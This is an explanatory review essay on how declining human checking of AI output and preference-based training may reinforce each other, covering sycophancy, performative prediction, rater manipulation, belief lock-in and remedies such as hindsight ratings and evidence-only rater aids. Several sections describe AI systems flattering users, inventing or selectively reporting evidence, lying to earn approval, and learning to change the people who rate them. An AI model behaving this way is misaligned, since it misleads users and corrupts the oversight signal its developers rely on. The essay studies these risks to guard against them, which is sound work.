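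Like the older automation experiments, this test hid a rare failure among routine events while people were busy with something else. It measured whether people caught the danger, not whether they checked, and a tester could have read the command without understanding it. But the command was so obviously dangerous that it's more likely most testers who missed it didn't read it. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and those who got through 50 requests may have been people who click quickly. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check by default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

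### When the work outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI. The table shows how the share of pull requests receiving each kind of review changed.

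| Kind of review | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that drew a human comment nearly halved, but the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so the number with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds. The number of reviewers grew by half, so the amount of visible checking per reviewer, measured by comments, stayed about the same. The median reviewer commented on around three changes a month throughout, while approving about twice as many without comment.

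Workload explains the fall in human review better than growing trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-created were no less likely to receive a human review. After the goal was announced, the AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall was due to a management decision.

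He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-created changes. Neither measure would reveal bugs nobody had found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

These records are a better measure of checking than a survey would be, because a written comment usually means that someone read the change. But a reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully or not at all, so the true checking rate could have fallen by more or less than the table suggests.

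### Changes over repeated conversations

In *Tailored to you*, participants saw the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it, in every condition, whether or not it was personalised. If the model stayed the same, as it normally would in such a study, perceived competence rose without any improvement in the model, though people may have learned to use it better. The results concern what people thought of the chatbot and how much they told it about themselves, not whether they checked its answers.

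Repeated use can also change people's own judgment. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot had people judge, for example, whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad. People who repeatedly saw a biased AI's answers became more biased themselves, including in judgments they made before seeing its answer. Participants couldn't look up the right answer, so the experiments didn't measure checking. If something similar happened with factual questions, people would disagree with the assistant less often and so have less reason to check it.

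Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three phases, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The researchers had already removed every item their system misclassified, so the chatbot would usually argue for the right answer.

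Over the month, agreement with the chatbot in the conversations rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. Questioning also rose overall, from 12.8% to 15.6%, after peaking at 17.7%. The chatbot was nearly always right, so participants had few wrong answers to catch, and agreeing with it more is not a sign of poor judgment. Asking questions in the chat is also only one way to check an answer. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that people stop questioning AI as they get used to it.

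### Do people lose the skill to check?

In the same study, the chatbot improved participants' accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it, but their accuracy on new items without its help was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. They mainly got worse at recognising fakes.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Participants also judged items without help before each discussion, and their accuracy on those items didn't change significantly. If they had become worse at recognising fake news, that accuracy should have fallen too. They may instead have made less effort on the items that followed the chatbot's help, or been tired by then. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so it is also unclear how people would have changed over a month without one.

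In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

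The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27 (*p* = .010). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, though the researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them, which probably taught them to recognise such errors later.

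From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns in how people used the AI assistant. Average quiz scores were below 40% in the three patterns where people relied on it heavily, and at least 65% in the three where they asked about concepts or requested explanations. One of the low-scoring patterns consisted of four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or verify their code. Asking the AI to check their code doesn't seem to have taught them to check it themselves. But each pattern had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have learned more anyway.

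This experiment measured the skills needed to check AI answers, not how often people check them. The participants failed to gain a skill in an hour, which doesn't show that experts would lose one over years. Someone who already knows Trio well might delegate the same tasks to AI without forgetting anything.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows why such skill matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and a model rated how much the user in each one seemed to know about the task. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, experts still succeeded in 15% of cases and novices in 4%, counting only successes confirmed by evidence. Novices gave up in 19% of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5% to 7%. Experts also let the agent do more at a time. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions, compared with five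 for novices.

People who give an agent more freedom can therefore also supervise it better. However, the method explains part of this result, because the model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and by who corrected whom. The comparison is also between different people, and expertise in a subject isn't the same as experience with AI. If novices rely on AI so heavily that they never become experts, long experience with AI could leave them worse at catching its errors.

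### Habit, justified trust or lost skill?

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, too quickly for the testers to have lost any skill or for a new model to have earned their trust. Habit or fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people can also learn from a run of good results. A simple formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next event is bad at

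1 / (*n* + 2)

after *n* good ones in a row. After five safe commands, the estimate is 14%, and after 50 it is about 2%. By the rule for when to check, a careful tester would have had less reason to read the fifty-first command than the sixth.

This defence works only if the tester could tell that the earlier commands were safe. Someone who approves 50 commands without reading them has learned only that nothing visibly went wrong. In many conversations, a wrong answer has no visible consequence for weeks, or at all, so a long record of apparent success may be weak evidence of accuracy.

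Some evidence supports the view that people check less because the AI has improved. Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among all users, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the only cause. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because people take time to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce gradual growth.

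Even justified trust can be bad for training. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, as in the earlier example. If 20% of answers are wrong and a person checks them all, four wrong answers in every hundred get through. If a better model is wrong only 5% of the time and the person stops checking, five get through. The person is barely worse off and saves a lot of time, but the share of wrong answers that get through has risen from 20% to 100%. If the person rates everything that gets through as good, the ratings no longer contain any information about the model's remaining mistakes.

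Data from He and colleagues suggest workload as a fourth explanation, which the older automation research would also predict. To distinguish the four, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, plant errors at a known rate, occasionally test those people without AI, and log what they look up. Tools for this logging already exist. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) records whether people follow a model's links or search the web independently, and Yazan and colleagues' browser extension did something similar. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only cause.

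| Cause | Same model, constant error rate and workload | After a switch to a more accurate model | Tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Checking keeps falling | No extra fall | Skill unchanged |
| Justified trust | Checking settles once people know the error rate | Checking falls further | Skill unchanged |
| Lost skill | Checks catch fewer errors | No extra fall | Skill falls |
| Workload | Checking stays level | Checking falls only if there is more to review | Skill unchanged |

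The causes may reinforce one another, since people who lose skill also have less reason to check. Giving some participants more time to check would help isolate the effect of workload.

### Exposure to AI or a change in training?

None of these studies links a change in checking to a change in how developers trained a model. They show what happens as people use AI more, regardless of why the AI behaves as it does. People could become complacent even about a tool that isn't trained on human approval, such as a calculator.

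Three new Claude models were released during the period He and colleagues studied, but the company's records didn't show which model each programmer used, and the releases coincided with a steep rise in use. The researchers therefore couldn't separate the effects of new models from those of growing use on the amount of code produced, let alone on review. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, the rise in risky conversations also roughly coincided with a model release, but nobody traced the rise to a change in training.

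To establish this link, researchers would have to train two versions of a model differently, randomly assign people to them, and record how much those people check over the following weeks. Han and colleagues did the first two at Meta when they gave users chatbots trained with different weights on predicted hearts. They counted the hearts users gave, but not how often users checked the chatbots' answers.

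## Can the loop strengthen itself?

Suppose all four links hold at once, in the harmful direction, and people start checking less for some outside reason, such as a heavier workload. The loop could add almost nothing to that decline or keep enlarging it, depending on how strongly each link affects the next.

### A small model

All the numbers in this model are invented. Sycophancy, the share of mistaken users the assistant agrees with, rises by 0.5 percentage points for each point the checking rate falls. The checking rate in turn falls by *g* points for each point sycophancy rises.

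Take *g* = 1 and an outside fall of 0.1 in checking. Sycophancy rises by 0.05, which lowers checking by another 0.05, which raises sycophancy by 0.025, and so on. As long as 0.5*g* lies between −1 and 1, the total fall in checking is

0.1 × (1 + 0.5*g* + (0.5*g*)² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.5*g*)

The table counts the outside fall as the first round.

| *g* | Fall after five rounds | Final fall |
|---|---|---|
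| −1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Keeps growing until it reaches a limit |

A loop can therefore strengthen itself without growing forever. At *g* = 1, it doubles the original fall and then settles. At *g* = 1.6, it multiplies the fall by five, but so slowly that after five rounds of training a developer would have seen only about two-thirds of the total fall. If people grow suspicious of flattery and check more, *g* is negative and the loop shrinks the original fall.

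No published study seems to have measured *g*, and even its sign is uncertain. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement raised trust, and Yazan and colleagues found that more trusting people checked less. Together, these findings hint that *g* is positive. But *Position* argues that optimising narrowly for short-term approval can undermine trust, which would lower *g*.

The fixed 0.5 is also too simple. In the earlier example of how much checking would be enough, agreement after training rose by only 3 points when checking fell from 80% to 50%, but by 49 points when it fell from 30% to 10%. By the same arithmetic, the loop would run away at a *g* of about 10 in the first range, but only about 0.4 in the second. The same loop could therefore have little effect for years and then run away once checking falls far enough.

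The loop could also get stuck with nobody checking answers. Suppose people in that example would check half of all answers if the assistant never agreed with a mistake, and 0.6 percentage points fewer for each percentage point of sycophancy. If every new version starts from the same base model, the loop can settle with either people checking about 48% of answers and the assistant agreeing with 4% of mistaken users, or nobody checking and the assistant agreeing with 88%. If a busy period pushed checking below about 13% for long enough that the developer trained a new version on the resulting ratings, checking would fall to zero and stay there after the workload eased.

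People can produce a similar effect by copying one another, even if the AI never changes. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. When seeing others use answers unchecked made doing so more attractive, a measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Here too, the mathematics allows two stable states if people respond strongly enough to one another. The simulation didn't get stuck in either, apparently because the simulated people differed and their circumstances kept changing. Real people also differ, so the tipping point in the invented example is probably too sharp.

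### When does retraining settle?

Computer scientists have a general theory of models that change the data they learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new defaults, they seem to confirm the model's earlier predictions.

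They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining then returns the same model. Their main theorem gives a condition for getting there. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes, and let β and γ describe the error that training minimises. (This β is not the optimisation pressure.) A large β means that a small change in the data can greatly change the direction of training, and a large γ means that the best fit is sharply defined. Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two versions by at most

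ε × β / γ

Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if this factor is below 1, but may not converge if it is 1 or above. The factor plays the same role as 0.5*g* in the small model, and one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples has a stable point of the same form, μ / (1 − ε), where μ is the effect that would exist without feedback.

Retraining can settle on a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under further conditions a stable model is close to the best one available, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a follow-up, describes a case in which retraining converges on the worst model. A developer whose assistant has stopped changing between versions therefore can't conclude that the loop is harmless, since it can also settle at 88% agreement with nobody checking.

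The theorem applies only loosely to assistants. It requires a well-behaved error function with a single best fit, which large neural networks don't have. It also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data, but people who have lost the habit of checking may not regain it if an older version is released again.

### Could training reward changing the rater?

In performative prediction, the data shift as a side effect. An assistant trained to win approval may also gain by changing the people who give that approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a single reward function scores every action. In their version, the scores depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their judgment, and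 the AI's actions can change that state. A habit of checking would count as part of it.

In the paper's main example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first attempt at −100. Once converted, he scores each further attempt at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so it should convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

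Preference-based training may be worse than this, because people usually rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to scoring everything by the person's final state. Under that scoring, Bob's original objection doesn't count, and converting him earns a reward in a single step. Similarly, if an answer convinces the man with the sore back that ibuprofen is safe for him, he is already convinced when he rates it. Training a new reward model later may not help, because it would learn from Bob after his views have changed.

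Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. One permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would accept over the AI doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. Counting rewards over a longer period can expose delayed harms, such as the loss of trust after clickbait attracts clicks, but it also gives the system time for slower kinds of influence. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight faces the same trade-off.

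Training won't necessarily find a behaviour just because there is an incentive for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when it does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. A news recommender, for instance, can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

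Researchers built a small test in which a deliberately bad guess made later guesses easier. Programs that learned only from their current error almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained many such programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs in large populations often learned to guess badly now to score better later, though the researchers had not changed the goal. In a simulated news service, the same selection method improved predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster.

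A company that tries several versions of an assistant on users and releases the most popular one is selecting in a roughly similar way. It could therefore favour versions that make users easier to please, even if it trained each version only on single answers. The effect should be weaker than in the experiments, where larger populations and more frequent selection made the problem worse, because companies compare fewer assistants and do so less often.

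### Can false beliefs lock in?

Developers of later models also learn from people whom earlier models have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In one mathematical model, many people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also consults an AI, which forms its estimate from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their beliefs twice. The AI then updates its estimate from those beliefs, and people count them again when they next consult it. Early measurement errors can then carry so much weight that later measurements no longer correct them.

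Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Lock-in occurs when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For lock-in, both weights need only exceed 0.1 in a group of 100 people, or 0.001 in a group of a million. The lower threshold may not make lock-in more likely in larger groups. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, the weights probably shrink as the group grows, since a person's view matters less in a poll of millions than in a talk with five friends.

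Everyone in this model keeps measuring forever, so a steady rate of checking doesn't prevent lock-in by itself. Whether lock-in occurs depends on how much weight people give to their own measurements compared with what the AI tells them.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people. The simulated people held opinions on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. In every case, they converged near one extreme. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the simulated people had no new evidence to consider and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. Most of the topics also have no known right answer, so the result doesn't show that the simulated people converged on false beliefs.

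The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT's models, collected through a site that offered access to them. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Other results were less consistent. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

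Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the changes occurred. A new version of a chatbot may, for example, change what people use it for. A narrower range of topics doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, let alone became false. The study also didn't measure whether people checked the chatbot's answers.

### A spiral within one conversation

Retraining takes weeks or months, but a conversation can reinforce itself in an afternoon. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this requires a careless user. Its simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she adjusts her confidence by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, given what she believes about its source.

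The user starts undecided between two claims, for example that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, more often favoring the claim she thinks is more likely. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

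| Chatbot | User who assumes it is impartial | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Risk rises with sycophancy, reaching 50% when every answer is sycophantic | Much lower, but raised when 10% to 50% of answers are sycophantic |
| Reports only true evidence | Lower, but raised even when 10% of answers are sycophantic | Lower still, but raised from 20% upwards |

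"Raised" means significantly above the very small risk with an impartial chatbot. The informed user was safer with an extremely flattering chatbot than with a moderately flattering one, because she quickly noticed the extreme flattery and stopped listening. She was more vulnerable to selected truths than to invented claims, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require laziness or poor reasoning. We can't use it to estimate how often real conversations spiral, because its numbers are arbitrary and real users may stop, argue or ask a friend. The simulated user also can't check anything, because all her evidence comes through the chatbot.

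Suppose that each piece of evidence she looks up herself points to the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time. Each check would then move her toward the truth by an average of a fifth of one piece of evidence. A single invented confirmation, which she takes at full value, would cancel about five checks, so an occasional search wouldn't be enough to protect her. Checking helps least with beliefs that no single source can settle. Where there is a much stronger source, such as a medicine leaflet, reading it once could outweigh many rounds of reassurance.

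### What works against the loop?

Users who notice sycophancy can complain or leave, as some did after the GPT-4o update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who stopped trusting ChatGPT's opinion of their work because it approved of everything. But only about 1.29% of the discussions it analysed reported this loss of trust, and some users welcomed the affirmation. People may also overrate their ability to notice sycophancy. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a 32.2-percentage-point gap between participants' confidence in their checking and their competence at it.

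Sycophancy can also hide the very faults that would make people leave. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the probability that someone keeps using an AI as

exp(−γ × (1 − *s*) × *d*²)

where *d* is the distance between the person's values and the AI's, γ is the person's sensitivity to it, and *s* is sycophancy. If γ*d*² is 2, a person who sees the mismatch clearly keeps using the AI 14% of the time. At *s* = 0.9 the figure is 82%. This is an assumption written as a formula, not a finding, but it fits what Sharma and colleagues saw in Claude conversations, where users who had adopted false beliefs went on approving of them. Departures can even mislead the developer. If the users who dislike flattery leave, the remaining ratings improve, and the flattering version appears to have succeeded.

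Using raters who are not users weakens the loop, because the people whose habits change are then not the people whose judgments train the AI. If users' own ratings supply only 30% of the training signal in the small model, and the hired raters' habits don't change, the model's 0.5 becomes 0.15. At *g* = 1.6, an outside fall of 0.1 then grows to 0.13 instead of 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data offer some support, since hired annotators favoured agreement much less than people voting on answers to their own questions. The separation is incomplete, though, because raters use AI assistants too and may bring their habits to work. A company can also undo it by releasing whichever version users prefer. And when an answer can't be tested quickly, such as advice on whether to leave a job, a hired rater with plenty of time may judge it no better than the person who asked.

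Separate evaluations for sycophancy don't depend on users noticing it, and some work even without a known right answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark that includes moral conflicts told from either side. In 48% of cases, models affirmed whichever side the user took. Both judgments can't be correct, so the test exposes sycophancy. However, it doesn't show which side deserved support, and an assistant could pass by never supporting anyone.

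An evaluation also detects only the problems it tests for. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found nearly twice as much sycophancy when users expressed inflated views of themselves as when they proposed something unethical. A test built on unethical proposals would have missed much of the problem. The standard tests that Williams and colleagues ran likewise missed a model that manipulated only 2% of its users. Even a good test has no effect unless the developer is willing to hold back a version that users like.

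Rewards based on tests or proofs don't depend on human approval. If a program has to run or a proof has to pass a checker, the model gains nothing by agreeing with the user. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this works much better when the reward requires full correctness than when it requires passing only a couple of easy tests. Most advice can't be rewarded this way because there is no test for it. Qiu and colleagues also name abilities that models acquire without learning from people as a force against lock-in, though they don't settle how strong that force is.

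An assistant's success on tasks with tests, such as coding, might even strengthen the loop on tasks without them. Someone whose assistant has written a hundred working programs has good reason to check its code less often. They may also stop checking its medical advice, though rewarding working code doesn't train the assistant to give accurate medical advice. An experiment could test whether trust spreads this way by making an assistant more accurate at one kind of task and recording how often people check its answers on another.

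## What weakens the loop?

Developers can act on every link of the loop. They have the most control over the first link, because they hire the raters and decide how long they spend on an answer, what they can look up and what help they get. In the earlier example about how much checking is enough, more checking by raters sharply reduced the trained assistant's agreement with mistaken users. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with real ratings, but several experiments have tested what makes raters more accurate.

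### Better-equipped raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of improving ratings at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, after people in the same pool had practised the task. Weaker raters may also have dropped out in between.

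A developer can also reserve raters' time for the cases that need it. Jain and colleagues built an automated checker that searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. The checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. The majority verdict of several raters was right on 71.3% of those 280. Using the raters' verdicts for them and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On a fixed budget, this approach could give raters almost seven times as long on each hard sentence as they would have if they rated every sentence.

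This works only if the AI's confidence falls when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on questions about science, long texts and deception, and gained just 0.4 percentage points over using the AI alone. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

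### AI helpers for raters

Another approach is to have an AI point out possible errors to the rater. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers for this purpose, and OpenAI's CriticGPT followed in 2024. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Raters can over-rely on the helper just as users over-rely on an assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the helper, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

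Jain and colleagues tested this by showing groups of raters different parts of the checker's work. On the 280 hard sentences, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time when the checker's verdict was right, and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the checker's search results and selected quotations did better when the verdict was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%). Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this, although the checker's confidence was low for all of these sentences and the interface labelled even 65% as "low".

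The researchers also showed some raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help them when the checker was right.

Showing raters only evidence seems to be the best design, though its benefit didn't last. When several raters with evidence judged each hard sentence and the checker judged the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted raters. Practice may explain some of that gain, because the assisted ratings came later and from a pool that included people who had already done the task. In the final round, the same arrangement reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. By then evidence no longer helped, and raters who saw the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than raters working alone.

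Newer experiments have had similar trouble. Xu and colleagues showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

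Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by listing three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. They collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions on topics such as factual claims, deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority verdict of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 61.7% with it. Overall accuracy changed little, but which questions the raters got right changed a lot. On questions that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. Sonnet got 34.7% of all questions wrong, so the number of its errors that raters could correct fell from about 13 to 7 per hundred questions.

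A second form of help had almost the same effect. Gemini split each question into parts and left the uncertain ones to the rater. In one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues didn't design these as causal comparisons, and the helpers couldn't search the web, which must have made some of their suggestions worse. The result still matters for training because a model learns most from ratings when it is wrong and the rater knows it. Help that raises raters' overall accuracy can still remove many of those cases, and a developer who tracks only overall accuracy won't notice.

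Replacing the raters with a second AI is unlikely to solve this. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to get the same questions wrong as each other more often than either model got the same questions wrong as people.

### Rebalancing the comparisons

A developer can change how much each rating counts after collecting it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether users' claims in preference data are valid, then reweighting the data so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. They didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so the proposal is untested.

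In a hypothetical example, 80% of users are right, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish these cases learns from data in which agreement wins 56% of comparisons, so it rewards agreement everywhere. If the developer gives the two groups of users equal weight, agreement wins 50% of comparisons and the reward model stops favoring it. This protects users who are wrong, but it also removes the reward for agreeing with users who are right. Training the reward model to distinguish true claims from false ones would be better, though harder.

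Rebalancing also works only if raters prefer corrections when the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement by a larger margin for invalid moral and interpersonal claims than for valid factual ones, so giving the invalid claims more weight would increase the pressure to agree. Developers would have to collect new ratings for those claims, perhaps from people given different instructions.

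The right weights would also differ between datasets. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Someone also still has to establish which claims are valid, as with the penalty on agreement described earlier.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

People usually rate an answer before they know how things turn out, so their rating depends on what they expect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant can therefore earn approval either by helping people make better decisions or by making them too optimistic about the decisions they have made.

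Their remedy is to show the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

rating now = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

rating in hindsight = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is a possible state of the world, *a* is what the user does after the conversation, and *U* is how well that works out. The user's beliefs after reading the answer are *b*, while *P* comes from a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation. The assistant's answer can change both *b* and *a*, but it can't change *P*. Under hindsight ratings, the assistant therefore gains only by leading the user to a better decision.

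Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely says that a set has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so immediate ratings reward the lie. Ratings given in hindsight favor the honest answer, because the lie turns out to be worth −1.

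Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers about shopping, restaurants and courses. Only the assistant could see a table of each option's features. As training on immediate ratings progressed, customers became more satisfied but their outcomes got worse. When the training instead used ratings given after customers saw the simulated results of their choices, both satisfaction and outcomes improved.

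The researchers then had 200 people use pre-written answers from two trained versions of a shopping assistant. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, which counted as regret. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and outcomes from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
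|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome. Someone running a live test that collected only those ratings could have picked the worse assistant.

Simulation has an advantage over waiting for real consequences, because a simulator can reveal a mistake that the user would never have discovered.

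But the simulator has to predict outcomes accurately. In the shopping task, the researchers could look up whether a television had 8K. For the man with the sore back, the simulator would have to account for the dangerous interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin. If it treated the combination as safe, as he did, it would predict a good outcome and reward the answer that confirmed his false belief. Training would still reinforce the error, even though being persuasive would no longer raise the assistant's reward.

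The shopping study also gave no new information to people who bought nothing, so their hindsight ratings couldn't reveal when an assistant had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. The evidence that the benefit extends to sycophancy in general is weak. On a standard test of whether a model follows users' stated preferences, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

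Where a good automatic test exists, as for many programs, a developer doesn't need a simulator.

### Written rules

Companies also publish documents on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and both discourage sycophancy. Written rules affect a model only through the training that applies them, and they can conflict. For example, a judge may apply both a rule against flattery and a rule in favor of being supportive.

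In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, the criteria for supportiveness, which rewarded answers that validated the user's views, did the most damage. Training with them led to inappropriate agreement about six percentage points more often than training with criteria that emphasised the opposite. Averaged over all the values the researchers selected, the difference was only 0.3 points after 10 training steps, but it grew with further training. Developers could use the same method to test a rule before adopting it, by training small models with and without it and comparing how often they agree with mistaken users.

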